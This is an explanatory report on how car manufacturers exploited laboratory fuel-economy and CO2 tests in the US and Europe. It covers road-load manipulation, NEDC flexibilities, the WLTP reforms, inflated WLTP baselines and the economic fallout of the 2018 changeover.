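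The evidence of gaming is stronger for pollutants than for fuel economy. EPA found that manufacturers had often neglected emissions outside the test. Manufacturers' incentives may explain the difference, because drivers notice when a car uses too much fuel but cannot tell how much carbon monoxide it emits.

### The number behind all five tests

The new method still relied on manufacturers' own measurements of "road load", the resistance of air, tyres and moving parts, which they recorded in the coast-down test. A road-load figure that was too low made a car appear more fuel-efficient in all five tests, including the two that count for CAFE.

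In 2012 EPA audited a Hyundai Elantra and got results that differed from the company's reported figures. It had also received consumer complaints about Hyundai's mileage figures, according to WardsAuto's *Hyundai, Kia to Restate Fuel Economy After EPA Determines Tests Faulty*. The agency widened its investigation to other models and to Kia, which used the same testing group. According to EPA's *Hyundai and Kia Clean Air Act Settlement* (2014), the companies had tested in a temperature range in which their cars coasted farther, prepared the tyres to get better results and picked favourable runs instead of averaging them all. In some cases they had relied mainly on runs with a tailwind.

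Sung Hwan Cho, a Hyundai executive, called these "honest procedure errors". Autoblog (2014) reported that the company later admitted a data-processing error but attributed the rest to its interpretation of rules that gave manufacturers "broad latitude" over test conditions. The rules were loose, but measuring a car's resistance with a tailwind seems hard to justify.

In November 2012 Hyundai and Kia lowered the combined fuel-economy rating by 1 mpg for about 580,000 vehicles, by 2 mpg for 240,000 and by 3 or 4 mpg for 80,000. They promised owners debit cards covering the cost of the extra fuel, plus 15% for the inconvenience. Owners could have the cards topped up for as long as they kept the car, according to Gardner Web's *Hyundai, Kia Overstated Fuel Economy Claims*.

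The government's case, settled two years later, covered about 1.2 million vehicles. Hyundai and Kia paid a $100 million penalty and gave up greenhouse gas credits worth more than $200 million, which they had claimed for beating the emissions standard. They also agreed to spend about $50 million on better testing and on audits by a separate team that could not see the original results. Attorney General Eric Holder acknowledged that inflated claims can take sales from other manufacturers, but the penalty went to the federal government and California, not to those manufacturers.

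Other manufacturers had to correct their labels too. Ford reported its own error to EPA and cut the combined figure for its Lincoln MKZ Hybrid from 45 to 38 mpg. EPA's *Fuel Economy Label Updates* also lists Volkswagen group petrol cars whose software sometimes changed gear differently during the official test. Their combined figures fell by at most 1 mpg.

In February 2015 EPA issued guidance, applying from the 2017 model year, on how it would audit road load (Autoblog, 2015). The guidance specified how worn the tyres could be and how far the car should have been driven before the test. It also extended the check, previously made at 50 mph, to all speeds up to 70 mph, according to Naylor Network's *EPA Unveils New Guidelines On Automaker MPG Label Tests*. These changes removed several choices that had made the coast-down test easy to exploit. But manufacturers still measure road load themselves,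 and the federal regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile allows them to use equivalent methods with "good engineering judgment".

Audits can also come late. In July 2024 EPA announced that about 5.9 million GM vehicles from model years 2012 to 2018 emitted on average over 10% more CO2 than GM's original tests had indicated. Most of the vehicles were older than the guidance, and EPA did not accuse GM of using a defeat device. GM said it had followed all the rules, according to Claims Journal (2024). It gave up credits for about 50 million tons of greenhouse gases and paid nearly $146 million in penalties for missing fuel-economy standards. Fortune (2024) reported that the vehicles could not be repaired and would stay on the road, using at least 10% more fuel than their window stickers showed.

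## Europe's laboratory fuel test: how the NEDC was exploited and what the WLTP changed

The coast-down test was a weak point in Europe too, and the NEDC also gave manufacturers many choices that the American rules did not. The WLTP removed many of those choices and sharply reduced the gap between laboratory and real-world fuel consumption, but did not eliminate it.

### How researchers noticed the gap

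Europe had no official records of how much fuel cars used on the road, so ICCT collected records that drivers and companies kept for their own purposes. Its main source was Spritmonitor, a German website where motorists log their fuel use. ICCT's first study, in 2012, covered 28,000 cars and found that the gap between laboratory and on-road fuel use had grown from about 7% in 2001 to 21% in 2010.

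The 2015 edition of *From laboratory to road* used data on nearly 600,000 cars in six countries. Its eleven sources included Spritmonitor, a Dutch fuel-card company, a German leasing firm and several motoring magazines. All eleven showed the gap growing.

Drivers' habits cannot explain the growing gap. The Spanish website km77 has the same person drive every car along the same 500 km route around Madrid, with the air conditioning off, and the gap it measured still rose from 37% in 2010 to 47% in 2014. On Spritmonitor, even motorists who described their driving as economical exceeded the official figure by 29% in 2014. Falling official values explain only a small part of the growth. They make a fixed gap in grams a larger percentage, but this effect would have raised the Spritmonitor gap only from 8% in 2001 to 12% in 2014, when it actually reached 37%.

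ICCT's latest series (Díaz and colleagues, 2026) gives lower figures. The gap starts at 4% in 2001 and doesn't reach about 37% until 2016, whereas the 2015 edition put it at 40% by 2014. The difference is mainly due to company cars, whose drivers rarely pay for their own fuel and tend to use more of it. The 2015 edition gave company cars half the weight in its average, and found a gap of 45% for them and 36% for private cars. The 2026 series uses only Spritmonitor data for these years, and most cars on Spritmonitor are private.

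Díaz and colleagues also assume that a litre of petrol produces 2.28 kg of CO2, whereas the previous edition, by Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge (2024), used 2.34 kg. For a petrol car with a gap of 40%, this change alone lowers the gap by almost four percentage points. Neither change affects the upward trend.

### What targets and taxes did

European regulators created the NEDC's urban part to measure air pollutants, before anyone tested cars for CO2. For decades a manufacturer gained little from a low CO2 result. That changed after 2007, when the EU announced binding limits on the average CO2 emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. The limits became law in 2009 and enforcement began in 2012. The target for the whole new-car fleet was 130 grams per kilometre by 2015, then 95 grams by 2020–21.

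No manufacturer met the standard when the EU announced it. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, calculate that fines would have averaged €1,250 per car if manufacturers had left their fleets unchanged. France and Spain added to the pressure in 2008 by taxing cars according to their official CO2 values, as did Germany in 2009 and the Netherlands in 2010. Official emissions, which had been falling by about 1% a year, began to fall by about 4% a year.

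The economists Reynaert and Sallee studied 24 million fuel purchases by 266,000 Dutch drivers, most of them in company cars. The gap between official and actual fuel consumption was mostly between 12% and 20% for models released from 1998 to 2006, but almost 55% for models released in 2014. The economists could compare different model years, such as 2008 and 2009, in the same month, with the same weather and traffic. The increase remained after they accounted for distance driven, fuel type and the age of the car. They estimate that about 65% of the improvement in official fuel economy since the new policies began was false.

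All ten brands in the comparison showed a large increase, and the spread between models barely changed. This suggests the whole industry was gaming the test, which makes sense under a limit on fleet averages because a gram saved on any model helps. The timing is strong evidence that the policies caused the increase, but not proof, because the policies affected every manufacturer at about the same time and left no unaffected group for comparison.

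### The choices manufacturers could use

Manufacturers could lower the road load by choosing a smooth track, preparing the tyres, adjusting the brakes by hand so that they dragged less, and setting the wheels at angles that reduced rolling resistance. The rules also did not specify tyre pressure. The 2015 edition attributed about a quarter of the 2014 gap to road load. A later ICCT fact sheet (2016) raised the share to about a third.

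Manufacturers could also exploit the test's weight classes. Laboratories once simulated a car's weight by attaching heavy rotating discs to the rollers (Mock, 2011), so they tested every car in a class at the same weight. Suppose cars from 1,300 to 1,400 kg are all tested at 1,350 kg, and those in the next class at 1,450 kg. A manufacturer that removes 2 kg from a car weighing 1,401 kg cuts its test weight by 100 kg. Manufacturers therefore had a reason to cluster their models just below the limits. Electronic rollers had made the classes unnecessary long before the EU abandoned them. But the effect on the average car was probably small. Mock, Kühlwein and colleagues (2014), in *The WLTP*, expected the end of the classes to change average CO2 by less than 1%.

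The NEDC did not specify how full the battery should be, so a manufacturer could charge it fully beforehand and spare the engine the work of charging it during the test. The test driver could also save fuel by using the tolerances around the prescribed speed, which were 2 km/h and one second either way. Finally, the official value could differ from the measured one by up to 4%, so a car that emitted 104 grams in the laboratory could have an official value of 100. Regulators had meant these tolerances to absorb random variation, but a manufacturer could use them to lower the result every time.

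According to the 2015 edition, choices made during the laboratory test explained more than half of the gap. With road load included, flexibilities explained over three quarters. Technology that worked better in the test than on the road, such as stop-start systems, accounted for about a tenth, as did air conditioning and other equipment that the test left out. These shares came from a study for the Committee on Climate Change, in which researchers estimated each factor from published work and discussions with testing experts. Together, the estimates gave a gap of 35% for 2014, close to what private motorists recorded. This match supports the total but does not show that each share is right.

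A year later, a study for the European Commission disagreed. Ligterink, Smokers and colleagues (2016), in *Supporting analysis on real-world light-duty vehicle CO2 emissions*, found four causes of similar size:

- weather, driving patterns and vehicle weight that differed from the test
- equipment that the test left out
- testing optimised within the permitted limits
- technology designed for the NEDC

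On this account, flexibilities did not explain most of the gap. The study came from the Dutch research organisation TNO, but two of its five authors worked at ICCT and had also contributed to the earlier estimate. The study used data for whole fleets rather than extrapolating from tricks found on individual models. It also gave more weight to motorway driving, where small cars lose much of the advantage they have in the test.

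The two studies differ on how much of the gap came from flexibilities, but both attribute the gap's growth to manufacturers' adaptation to the test. Ligterink and colleagues found that only the last two of their four causes had increased since 2007. They also concluded that the gap had been small in earlier years by accident. The NEDC overstated the fuel that cars burn while idling and warming up, and it understated the effects of high speeds and cold weather, so the errors partly cancelled out. Manufacturers then reduced fuel use in the conditions that the test overstated, and the official figures fell much faster than consumption on the road.

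### Six years of negotiation

The WLTP came from a United Nations working group set up in November 2007, according to Umweltbundesamt (2019), Germany's environment agency. Its members wanted a test that was closer to real driving and that many countries would accept, so manufacturers wouldn't have to pay to test the same model several times. The group first met in June 2008, and the UN adopted the procedure in March 2014.

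Mock and colleagues counted who attended the meetings of the UN body in charge of the work. Industry representatives made up about 50–60% of participants and governments 20–30%. Most of the rest came from technical institutes, largely vehicle testing facilities. ICCT itself and the campaign group Transport & Environment were the only independent non-governmental organisations. It is not surprising that manufacturers attended, given their knowledge of vehicle testing, but few participants had both the expertise and a reason to find and close loopholes.

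Some technical questions took years to settle. Europe, Japan and the United States used different weight classes, and a January 2011 meeting on them ended without a decision, according to ICCT's *Inertia Classes in Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure Development* (2011). By then EPA had withdrawn from active participation because it was busy preparing American greenhouse gas standards. Japan and India stayed but announced that they would leave out the fastest part of the driving cycle. Meanwhile, in the Dutch fuel-card records that Ligterink and colleagues used, the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption grew from about 12% in 2008 to about 40% in 2014.

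### What the WLTP changed

The main changes, mostly as Mock and colleagues list them, were these:

| Part of the test | NEDC | WLTP | Effect on manufacturers' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving cycle | Gentle, often steady | Faster and more varied | Less reward for tuning to gentle driving |
| Gear changes (manual cars) | Same fixed pattern for every car | Calculated for each vehicle | Ends a pattern that suited some cars better than others |
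| Test weight | Empty car plus 100 kg, rounded to a class | Adds optional equipment and a payload; no classes | No gain from omitting equipment or staying just below a class limit |
| Tyres | Pressure and treatment not specified | Specified pressure; no heating or ageing | No baked or overinflated tyres |
| Brakes and wheel alignment | Adjustments not specified | No manual brake adjustment; wheels set as in production | No special settings for the coast-down |
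| Battery | Charge not specified | No charging before the emissions test | No free energy from a freshly charged battery |
| Tyre type and body shape | Worst or second-worst version in a family | Each version's own characteristics | Slightly less strict |

The last change made official values more accurate for individual cars, but it removed a safeguard. Under the NEDC, a manufacturer had to test an unfavourable version of the car and apply the result to related versions.

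For the EU version of the test, the Commission planned to correct results for some deviations and to tighten or remove several tolerances. It also planned to determine CO2 emissions at 14°C, close to the European average, instead of the UN's 23°C. The NEDC had allowed any temperature from 20 to 30°C.

The WLTP still kept air conditioning off and let manufacturers supply specially prepared pre-production cars. ICCT's 2015 edition warned that manufacturers might test in a fuel-saving "eco" mode that many drivers never select, or use new alternative methods for determining road load. TNO (2015) found that some of the WLTP's flexibilities could still noticeably affect the fuel result, although laboratories needed some leeway to avoid rejecting too many tests. It proposed correcting results when the driver departed from the prescribed speed.

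EU law now also requires national authorities to test cars already in use and verify their official WLTP values, as the European Commission explains.

### Whether the improvement lasted

Cars registered in 2018 offer the clearest comparison, because official values from both tests exist for that year. According to Díaz and colleagues, the Spritmonitor gap was 30% against NEDC values and about 8% against WLTP values, so the new test removed almost three quarters of the gap.

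The gap then began to grow again. For cars without a plug, including ordinary hybrids, it reached 11–12% in the drivers' logs for 2021–2023. On-board fuel meters, required in new cars since 2021, show a larger gap of 18% in 2021 and 19% in 2023. Díaz and colleagues had usable meter data for about 8 million cars, including plug-in hybrids.

It is not certain why the two sources differ, but company cars are again the likely reason. Company cars make up around 60% of new registrations in Europe, and earlier research found that their gap was about 8 points larger than that of private cars. A fleet with that mix should therefore have a gap almost 5 points larger than a sample of only private cars, which would explain most of the 5 to 7 point difference between the sources.

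ACEA, the European manufacturers' association, told Euractiv in *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds* that the drivers' logs were "not fully representative", that only the on-board meters were an official source, and that those meters had not been in use long enough to show a trend. But the meters show a larger gap than the logs do. TNO (2025) also checked the Dutch fuel-card records against the European meter data and concluded that the records represented the Dutch fleet well.

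The second objection is still partly valid. The increase from 18% to 19% is small, and the 2023 sample covers only 13% of that year's cars without a plug. Díaz and colleagues weighted their sample to match actual sales. Without those weights, the 2023 gap would be about 23%, so that year's result depends heavily on the weighting. Suarez, Tansini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards zero CO2 emissions*, analysed meter data from 7.7 million cars for the European Commission's research centre and did not weight by sales, yet their results for 2021 and 2022 were within a percentage point of ICCT's. The drivers' logs show a similar rise between 2021 and 2023 but suggest that the gap stopped growing in 2024.

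The WLTP has done better than expected so far. ICCT's 2015 edition forecast a gap of 23% in 2020 and 31% in 2025 as manufacturers found new loopholes, compared with 49% in 2020 if the NEDC had stayed in use. That forecast included plug-in hybrids, whose gap is far larger, so it is not strictly comparable with the results so far. The Committee on Climate Change reported an estimate that random tests of customers' cars, in the laboratory and on the road, could reduce the gap to 8%.

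Differences between brands remain a problem. Over 2021–2023 the average gap was 9% for Toyota and 26% for Renault and Fiat. If a Toyota and a Renault both have an official value of 120 grams and the average gap for their brand, the Toyota emits about 131 grams on the road and the Renault about 151, a difference that a buyer comparing their labels would not see. It is not possible to tell from the data how much of this difference comes from the manufacturers' testing and how much from the kinds of cars they sell or the way people drive them.

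Díaz and colleagues also estimate that average road emissions of new cars with combustion engines fell by only 1% between 2018 and 2023, while official values fell by 16%. The 1% figure is probably too low. It includes plug-in hybrids, and it is based on drivers' logs for 2018 but on-board meters for 2023. The meters give higher readings, so the switch makes any real reduction look smaller.

### Who gained and who lost

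ICCT's 2015 edition estimated that an average driver spent about €450 a year more on fuel than the official figure implied. Not all of this was a loss caused by gaming, because an accurate label would not have changed the fuel bill for the same car, though it would have led some buyers to choose a different one.

The ICCT estimated that the Netherlands, where car taxes are high, lost up to €3.4 billion a year in tax revenue, and that Germany lost up to €290 million a year in ownership tax on new cars. Reynaert and Sallee valued the missing emission reductions across Europe at $1.2 billion a year between 2010 and 2014, assuming that a ton of carbon does $40 of damage.

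More surprisingly, the economists concluded that car buyers may have gained from gaming. Gaming misleads buyers about running costs, so some buy the wrong car. But it also saves manufacturers the cost of meeting the standard honestly, and competition leads them to pass on part of that saving in lower prices. The economists simulated the Dutch car market of 2007 with a standard that required every manufacturer to cut its average emissions by 5%. Honest manufacturers met it by raising the prices of inefficient cars and lowering those of efficient ones, which raised the median price by €1,860. The economists then let all manufacturers game their results by 5% and assumed that buyers didn't notice. Compared with honest compliance, buyers gained €232 per household from lower prices and lost €17 from mistaken choices, a net gain of about €215.

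The result depends on honest compliance being expensive. In one version of the simulation, manufacturers could fit fuel-saving technology at the low costs estimated in a study for EU regulators. Gaming then cost buyers about €375 per household, because they missed out on technology that would have saved them more in fuel than it added to the price. The economists note that such engineering estimates are controversial and may leave out hidden costs. When manufacturers had no standard to avoid, gaming cost buyers €24 per household.

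The simulation also covers far less gaming than actually took place. Under the simulated 5% standard, buyers no longer benefited once gaming exceeded about 9%, although the real standard was also stricter than the simulated one. The calculation leaves out the effect on the climate, which was the reason for the standard. Average emissions per car were about 6% higher with gaming than with honest compliance.

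In the simulation with the 5% standard, a company that gamed the test while all its rivals were honest increased its profit by 38%, before any cost of the gaming itself. A company that stayed honest while all the others gamed lost 16% of its profit. Without the standard, the gain was 20% and the loss 10%, so the rule meant to reduce emissions also increased the profit a company lost by staying honest when its rivals gamed.

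## The switch from NEDC to WLTP: converted targets, inflated baselines and who paid

Cars got higher official CO2 values on the WLTP than on the NEDC. Dornoff, Tietge and Mock (2020), in an earlier study in ICCT's series, put the difference at about 21% for cars registered in 2018 that had both values. The EU had set its CO2 targets in NEDC grams, so applying them directly to WLTP results would have made them much harder to meet. Instead, it gave every new car two official values until the end of 2020 and converted the targets afterwards. This protected manufacturers from a sudden tightening, but it also gave them a reason to get high CO2 values on the new test.

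### The timetable

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1151* (2017) introduced the WLTP in two steps. From 1 September 2017, national authorities had to refuse approval to any new model that did not comply. From 1 September 2018, they also had to stop the sale and registration of any new car that did not comply, even if its model had been on the market for years. Each step applied to larger vans a year later.

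Dealers could still sell some of their old stock. The European Union's *Directive 2007/46/EC* (2007) let countries register a limited number of "end-of-series" cars, built while the old approval was still valid. One option capped them at 10% of the cars of the same types that had entered service there the year before. The allowance ended in September 2019.

The CO2 targets changed later than the test:

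| Period | Test for new cars | CO2 target |
|---|---|---|
| From September 2017 | WLTP for new models | 130 g/km on the NEDC scale |
| From September 2018 | WLTP for all cars except some old stock | 130 g/km on the NEDC scale |
| 2020 | WLTP | 95 g/km on the NEDC scale |
| 2021–2024 | WLTP | The 95 g target, converted to the WLTP scale for each manufacturer |
| From 2025 | WLTP | A percentage cut from a WLTP baseline |

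The gram figures are averages for the whole EU fleet. Each manufacturer's own target also depended on how heavy its cars were.

### Two official values for one car

In 2014 the EU had promised manufacturers "comparable stringency", meaning that a change of test would not make the existing targets harder. To keep that promise, it needed an NEDC value for every car that manufacturers now tested on the WLTP. Testing each car twice would have been expensive, so the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) developed a simulation program called CO2MPAS. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/1153* (2017) set out how to use it:

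1. The manufacturer declared a WLTP value and an NEDC value for the car.
2. A technical service tested the car on the WLTP. The measured result could not be higher than the declared one.
3. CO2MPAS used the measurements and the car's technical data to build a model of that car, then simulated the NEDC with it.
4. If the simulated value was more than 4% above the declared NEDC value, the manufacturer had to accept the simulated value or put the car through a real NEDC test.

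Authorities also ran real tests on a random 10% of the cars that passed the last step. If a manufacturer had declared an NEDC value that was too low, the Commission could raise the average for its whole fleet.

The researchers who built CO2MPAS started with 20 cars tested on both cycles in 2014. They used commercial software to simulate each car in 150 to 200 operating conditions, then checked CO2MPAS against 48 more cars. CO2MPAS did not cover hybrids, which still needed both tests.

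Some of the program's settings were political decisions. Dornoff and colleagues report that the Commission and the member states told CO2MPAS users to assume a full battery, even though the WLTP had banned charging the battery before the test. Manufacturers therefore kept the credit for charging it beforehand.

They lost the credit for others, such as the tolerances around the prescribed speed. *The changeover from the NEDC to the WLTP* (Kasten and Blanck, 2017), a paper from the German research organisation Öko-Institut, estimated that the converted values would be up to about 10% higher than the old NEDC values. The 2020 target could therefore become slightly harder to meet, despite the promise.

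### Why a high result became valuable

From 2021 the EU converted the targets instead of the results. Leaving aside later changes in the weight of its cars, a manufacturer's new target was:

WLTP target for 2021 = NEDC target for 2020 × (average WLTP value in 2020 ÷ average NEDC value in 2020)

Suppose a manufacturer has a target of 95 grams for 2020, and its cars average 95 on the NEDC and 110 on the WLTP. Its target for 2021 is then 110. If it instead declares WLTP values averaging 115 for the same cars, its 2021 target rises to 115. The higher WLTP values do not count against it in 2020, because the Commission still uses NEDC values to check compliance that year. Manufacturers therefore benefited most from having low NEDC values and high WLTP values in 2020.

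The Commission's proposal for later years made the 2020 results even more important. Nobody yet knew what typical WLTP values would be, so in 2017 the Commission proposed targets as percentage cuts from the 2021 level, 15% by 2025 and 30% by 2030. A manufacturer could inflate its results once, in 2020, and have easier targets for a decade.

Kasten and Blanck warned of this incentive in October 2017 and advised the EU to set the 2025 target in grams. They converted a range of NEDC targets that the European Parliament had suggested for 2025 to the WLTP scale in two ways. A percentage cut from the 2021 level, which the German and European manufacturers' associations had recommended, gave a target of 91 grams. A fixed conversion factor of 1.05, which ICCT had proposed, gave 77 grams.

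The easiest way to inflate the baseline was to declare a WLTP value higher than the measured one, which was legal. The Oeko-Institut's *CO2 emission standards for cars and vans* explains that authorities checked for declared values that were too low, but no rule prohibited values that were too high, because manufacturers had never had a reason to declare them. CO2MPAS simulated the NEDC value from the measured WLTP result, so declaring a higher WLTP value did not raise the NEDC value.

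A manufacturer could also make the car emit more during the WLTP test. This was harder to exploit, because the higher measurements went into CO2MPAS and raised the simulated NEDC value too. To avoid that increase, the manufacturer had to run a real NEDC test with the car set up differently.

### What the Commission found in July 2018

On 18 July 2018 the EU's climate and industry commissioners wrote to EU lawmakers that they had evidence of both methods. The campaign group Transport & Environment obtained the letter and an accompanying technical paper and described them in *Documents reveal*. In some WLTP tests, start-stop was off, so the engine kept running while the car stood still. In others, the car started with a depleted battery and burned extra fuel to charge it, or changed gear at higher engine speeds. The group's *Ending the cheating and collusion* (2018) reports that the Commission's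 scientists had data on around 100 approved vehicles and estimated that these practices raised the measured WLTP values by about 5%.

Manufacturers then declared values that were on average 4.5% above the measured ones, and up to 13% above for some models. The evidence for this was stronger than the evidence about the test set-ups because it only required comparing two recorded numbers. Officials said only that they had "some evidence" about the set-ups, Müller (2018) reported for the news agency AFP in *EU carmakers 'inflating' emissions to skew carbon targets*.

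Transport & Environment worked out what this would do to the 2025 target. Take a car that emits 100 grams per kilometre in a proper WLTP test. The altered set-up raises the result to 105, and the declaration raises it to about 110. A 15% cut from 110 gives a target of 93.5. If the manufacturer goes back to honest testing by 2025, it only has to cut the car's emissions from 100 to 93.5, or 6.5%, so more than half of the intended reduction disappears. An inflated baseline does less damage when the required cut is larger. With the 30% cut proposed for 2030, the target is 77 and the real cut is 23%, so less than a quarter of the reduction is lost.

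The manufacturers denied inflating their results. The German manufacturers' association, VDA, said that reporting higher emissions would be "counterproductive". Volkswagen said that independent institutions ran its tests under neutral supervision and that artificial increases could be "ruled out". PSA, the maker of Peugeot and Citroën, said there was "no cheating" at the group.

The VDA's argument had some basis, because a higher official value could mean more tax for the buyer. Transport & Environment used the same fact to argue that manufacturers must have colluded, since any company that inflated its values alone would have put its own cars at a disadvantage. But the conversion formula used each manufacturer's own results, so a company could gain an easier target for 2021 whatever its rivals did. The Öko-Institut expected most manufacturers to inflate their values for this reason, and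 thought the tax effect would only slightly discourage them. The commissioners' findings do not show that any agreement existed.

Some over-declaration is also legitimate. A manufacturer that tests a car only once has to declare at least 1% more than the measured value, and it may want a larger margin so that cars from the production line do not fail later checks. The JRC report *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles* (Suarez, Komnos and colleagues, 2023) compared declared and measured values for cars registered in 2020 and found an average difference of 4.8%. The difference was below 2% for Hyundai and Kia but above 6% for Seat and for Ford's German company. Hyundai and Kia evidently managed with a small margin, so caution alone probably does not explain the larger ones, but the figures cannot show what a manufacturer intended.

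### How the EU corrected the baseline

Stearns reported in *Carmakers Give European Union New Emissions-Testing Headache* that the commissioners proposed calculating the baseline from measured values instead of declared ones. The EU did this in two steps. In December 2018, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2043* clarified the test conditions so that a car's WLTP and NEDC tests would be comparable. It also required manufacturers to report the measured WLTP value of every new car registered in 2020.

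In April 2019, *Regulation (EU) 2019/631* made those values part of the baseline. Its annex defines the WLTP figure as "the average, for each manufacturer, of the measured CO2 emissions combined" for new cars registered in 2020, where "combined" means over the whole driving cycle. The Commission divides this average by the manufacturer's average NEDC value and multiplies the result by 95 grams. It then averages the manufacturers' figures, weighted by the number of cars each registered in 2021.

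Suarez, Komnos and colleagues made the calculation with data on 11.4 million cars. On average, the measured WLTP values were 1.157 times the NEDC values, and the declared ones were 1.211 times. Using the measured values, the baseline came to 110.1 grams and the 2025 target to 93.6. With the declared values, they would have been about 115 and 98 grams, so the correction made the 2025 target about 4 grams stricter.

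The EU still calculated the targets for 2021 to 2024 from declared values, so manufacturers that had over-declared in 2020 kept the benefit for those four years. The incentive to over-declare therefore remained in 2020, and the average difference was no smaller than in the Commission's first sample. Dornoff and colleagues had recommended lowering the target of any manufacturer that intentionally inflated its values.

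The correction also left the old NEDC values in the formula. With ICCT's proposed conversion factor of 1.05 to 1.07, the 95-gram target would have become 100 to 102 grams on the WLTP scale instead of 110. Much of the difference comes from the promise to keep the targets comparably stringent. Manufacturers had used the NEDC's flexibilities to get low values, so the conversion gave them a correspondingly higher target under the WLTP, which no longer allowed those flexibilities.

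Inflated values also complicate measuring the real-world gap. If manufacturers overstated CO2 emissions in 2018, the gap for that year looks smaller than it should. Part of the growth measured after 2018 may therefore come from official values becoming less inflated, rather than from new ways of exploiting the WLTP. For this reason, Dornoff and colleagues warned at the time that the 2018 figures were preliminary.

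### What manufacturers and suppliers lost

Volkswagen had the most visible trouble with the September 2018 deadline. It warned that certification problems would delay up to 250,000 cars and cost billions of euros, and it closed factories on some days (Taylor, 2018, *WLTP bottlenecks to cost billions*). Volkswagen reported that its September deliveries fell by 41.5% in Western Europe and 18.1% worldwide.

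Some of those sales had only moved to earlier months. Manufacturers hurried to register cars with the old approval before the deadline, and Volkswagen described its summer as very strong. Its deliveries for January to September were still 4.2% higher than a year earlier. In Germany as a whole, new registrations fell 30.5% in September after a surge in August, according to an AFP report, *New emissions tests slash German car sales in September* (2018).

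The disruption was large enough to affect the German economy, which shrank by 0.2% in the third quarter of 2018. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, estimated in *Economic boom continues despite temporary lull* that the fall in car production could have taken 0.4 percentage points off growth that quarter. *The Weakness of the German Car Industry* (Leal, Lehmann and colleagues, 2019), a study for the research network EconPol Europe, estimated a loss of 0.75% of German output.

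The estimates differ mainly because they cover different losses. The Bundesbank left out the effects on other industries. Leal and colleagues started from the 9.4% fall in car production and added the losses of companies that supply the car industry or depend on it. They attributed the fall "mainly" to the WLTP, so their figure also includes losses from any other causes.

Suppliers had no part in certifying the cars but lost business when the factories stopped. EconPol Europe's *Weak German car industry hampers sectoral and global development of trading partners* put the loss at 0.9% of production for German makers of metal products and of rubber and plastics. The Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia each lost about 0.2% of their output.

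These were losses for one quarter, and the Bundesbank expected car production to return to normal before the end of the year. But German car production fell again, by 4.2% in the first quarter of 2019 and 2.4% in the second. Volkswagen had expected to complete almost all of its changeover by the end of 2018, so the new test probably explains little of the later decline.

### What buyers and treasuries paid

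Volkswagen increased its sales incentives before the deadline, according to Taylor, so buyers who took a car from old stock may have gained. Buyers who wanted a particular new car often had to wait or choose another. Even in Australia, where the WLTP did not apply, Volkswagen dropped several versions because its European factories could not supply them.

Many buyers also faced higher taxes on the same car. This could happen even in countries that kept taxing cars by their NEDC values, because the converted values were often higher than the old ones. The data company JATO found such increases both for cars whose values manufacturers had converted with CO2MPAS and for cars they had tested twice.

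Each country that moved its car tax to WLTP values had to decide whether to keep the extra revenue. Germany switched for cars first registered from September 2018 and left its tax rates unchanged. Owners paid €2 a year for every gram of CO2 per kilometre above 95, so the tax on a car whose official value rose from 120 to 145 grams went up by €50 a year. The Bundesbank listed the higher vehicle tax among the likely reasons for weak car sales that autumn.

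Other governments adjusted their tax tables. The Dutch finance ministry commissioned TNO to study the difference between the two tests, and *Aspects of the transition from NEDC to WLTP* (Cuelenaere, van Eijk et al., 2018) presented preliminary findings. In July 2020 the Netherlands moved its car purchase tax to WLTP values, with a new table intended to keep total revenue the same. Britain began taxing new company cars by their WLTP values in April 2020, but cut most of the rates for these cars by two percentage points for the first year and returned to the planned rates over the next two. Both governments gave up the revenue they would have collected by applying the old tables to the new values.

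### The test, the short notice or poor preparation

The test itself created a lot of work. Taylor reports that one test took about 48 hours. Suarez, Komnos and colleagues explain that a manufacturer could group versions of a model with the same engine and gearbox, test those with the highest and lowest energy demand, and calculate the rest, so Taylor exaggerates in saying that every version had to be tested. But each group still needed at least one new test, and Europe's certified test facilities had no free capacity until the end of 2019.

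Manufacturers had known since at least 2014, when the UN adopted the WLTP, that the test was coming. But the EU did not publish its detailed rules until 7 July 2017, less than two months before the first deadline and 14 months before the second (EU Monitor, *Regulation 2017/1151*, 2017). The rules filled 643 pages, and a later regulation corrected several technical errors in them (EUR-Lex). In spring 2018 the EU adopted a second set of WLTP rules and changes to its road tests for pollutants (ICCT, 2018).

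The Commission said in the EU regulation that it wanted to give authorities and manufacturers time to prepare while keeping as close as possible to the established calendar. The EU required every existing model to comply on the same day. A gradual introduction, like the EPA's three-year phase-in of new emissions tests from 2000, would have spread the work more evenly.

All manufacturers in Europe faced the same test and deadline, however, and some coped much better than others. The Volkswagen brand's share of German registrations fell to 10.1% in September 2018, compared with 19.1% for the year to date. Volkswagen normally led the market, but that month BMW (12.3%), Mercedes (11.2%) and Opel (10.2%) all outsold it, though BMW and Daimler, Mercedes' parent company, had said that some of their own models would miss the deadline.

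Volkswagen's chairman, Herbert Diess, told investors that one reason for the company's difficulties was that "engine development expertise has been lost." Taylor links this loss to the departure of senior engineers after the diesel scandal. The backlog was smaller for cars from Volkswagen's Mexican factory than for those from Wolfsburg, its main German plant.

Market shares for a single month are weak evidence, because Volkswagen may have moved more of its registrations into August than its rivals did. But that shift would not explain the delayed cars or the closed factories. The late rules and the single deadline probably made a shortage of test capacity likely for the whole industry, while Volkswagen's poor preparation made its losses much larger than necessary.

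## Volkswagen and the move to emissions tests on the road

The WLTP was still a fixed laboratory cycle that a car's software could recognise. The EU therefore added a test of NOx emissions on public roads. Officials had been working on it since 2011 but approved it only in October 2015, a month after American regulators accused Volkswagen of cheating.

### Three diesel cars in California

European researchers had found that diesel cars emitted several times the legal limit of NOx on the road. ICCT hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions in the United States, where the limit was stricter. The team proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

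The approach came from truck testing. Kappanna (2015), a member of the team, notes in *Development of a Reference Dataset to Evaluate PEMS Post-Processing Software* that on-road emissions limits for heavy engines had developed from the 1998 settlements. No American rule required similar tests of cars.

For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) checked three recent diesel cars for fault codes and fitted each with a portable emissions measurement system, a set of gas analysers that travels with the car. They drove five routes: a motorway into Los Angeles, a mountain road, and city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator, also tested two of the cars on the official city cycle in its laboratory.

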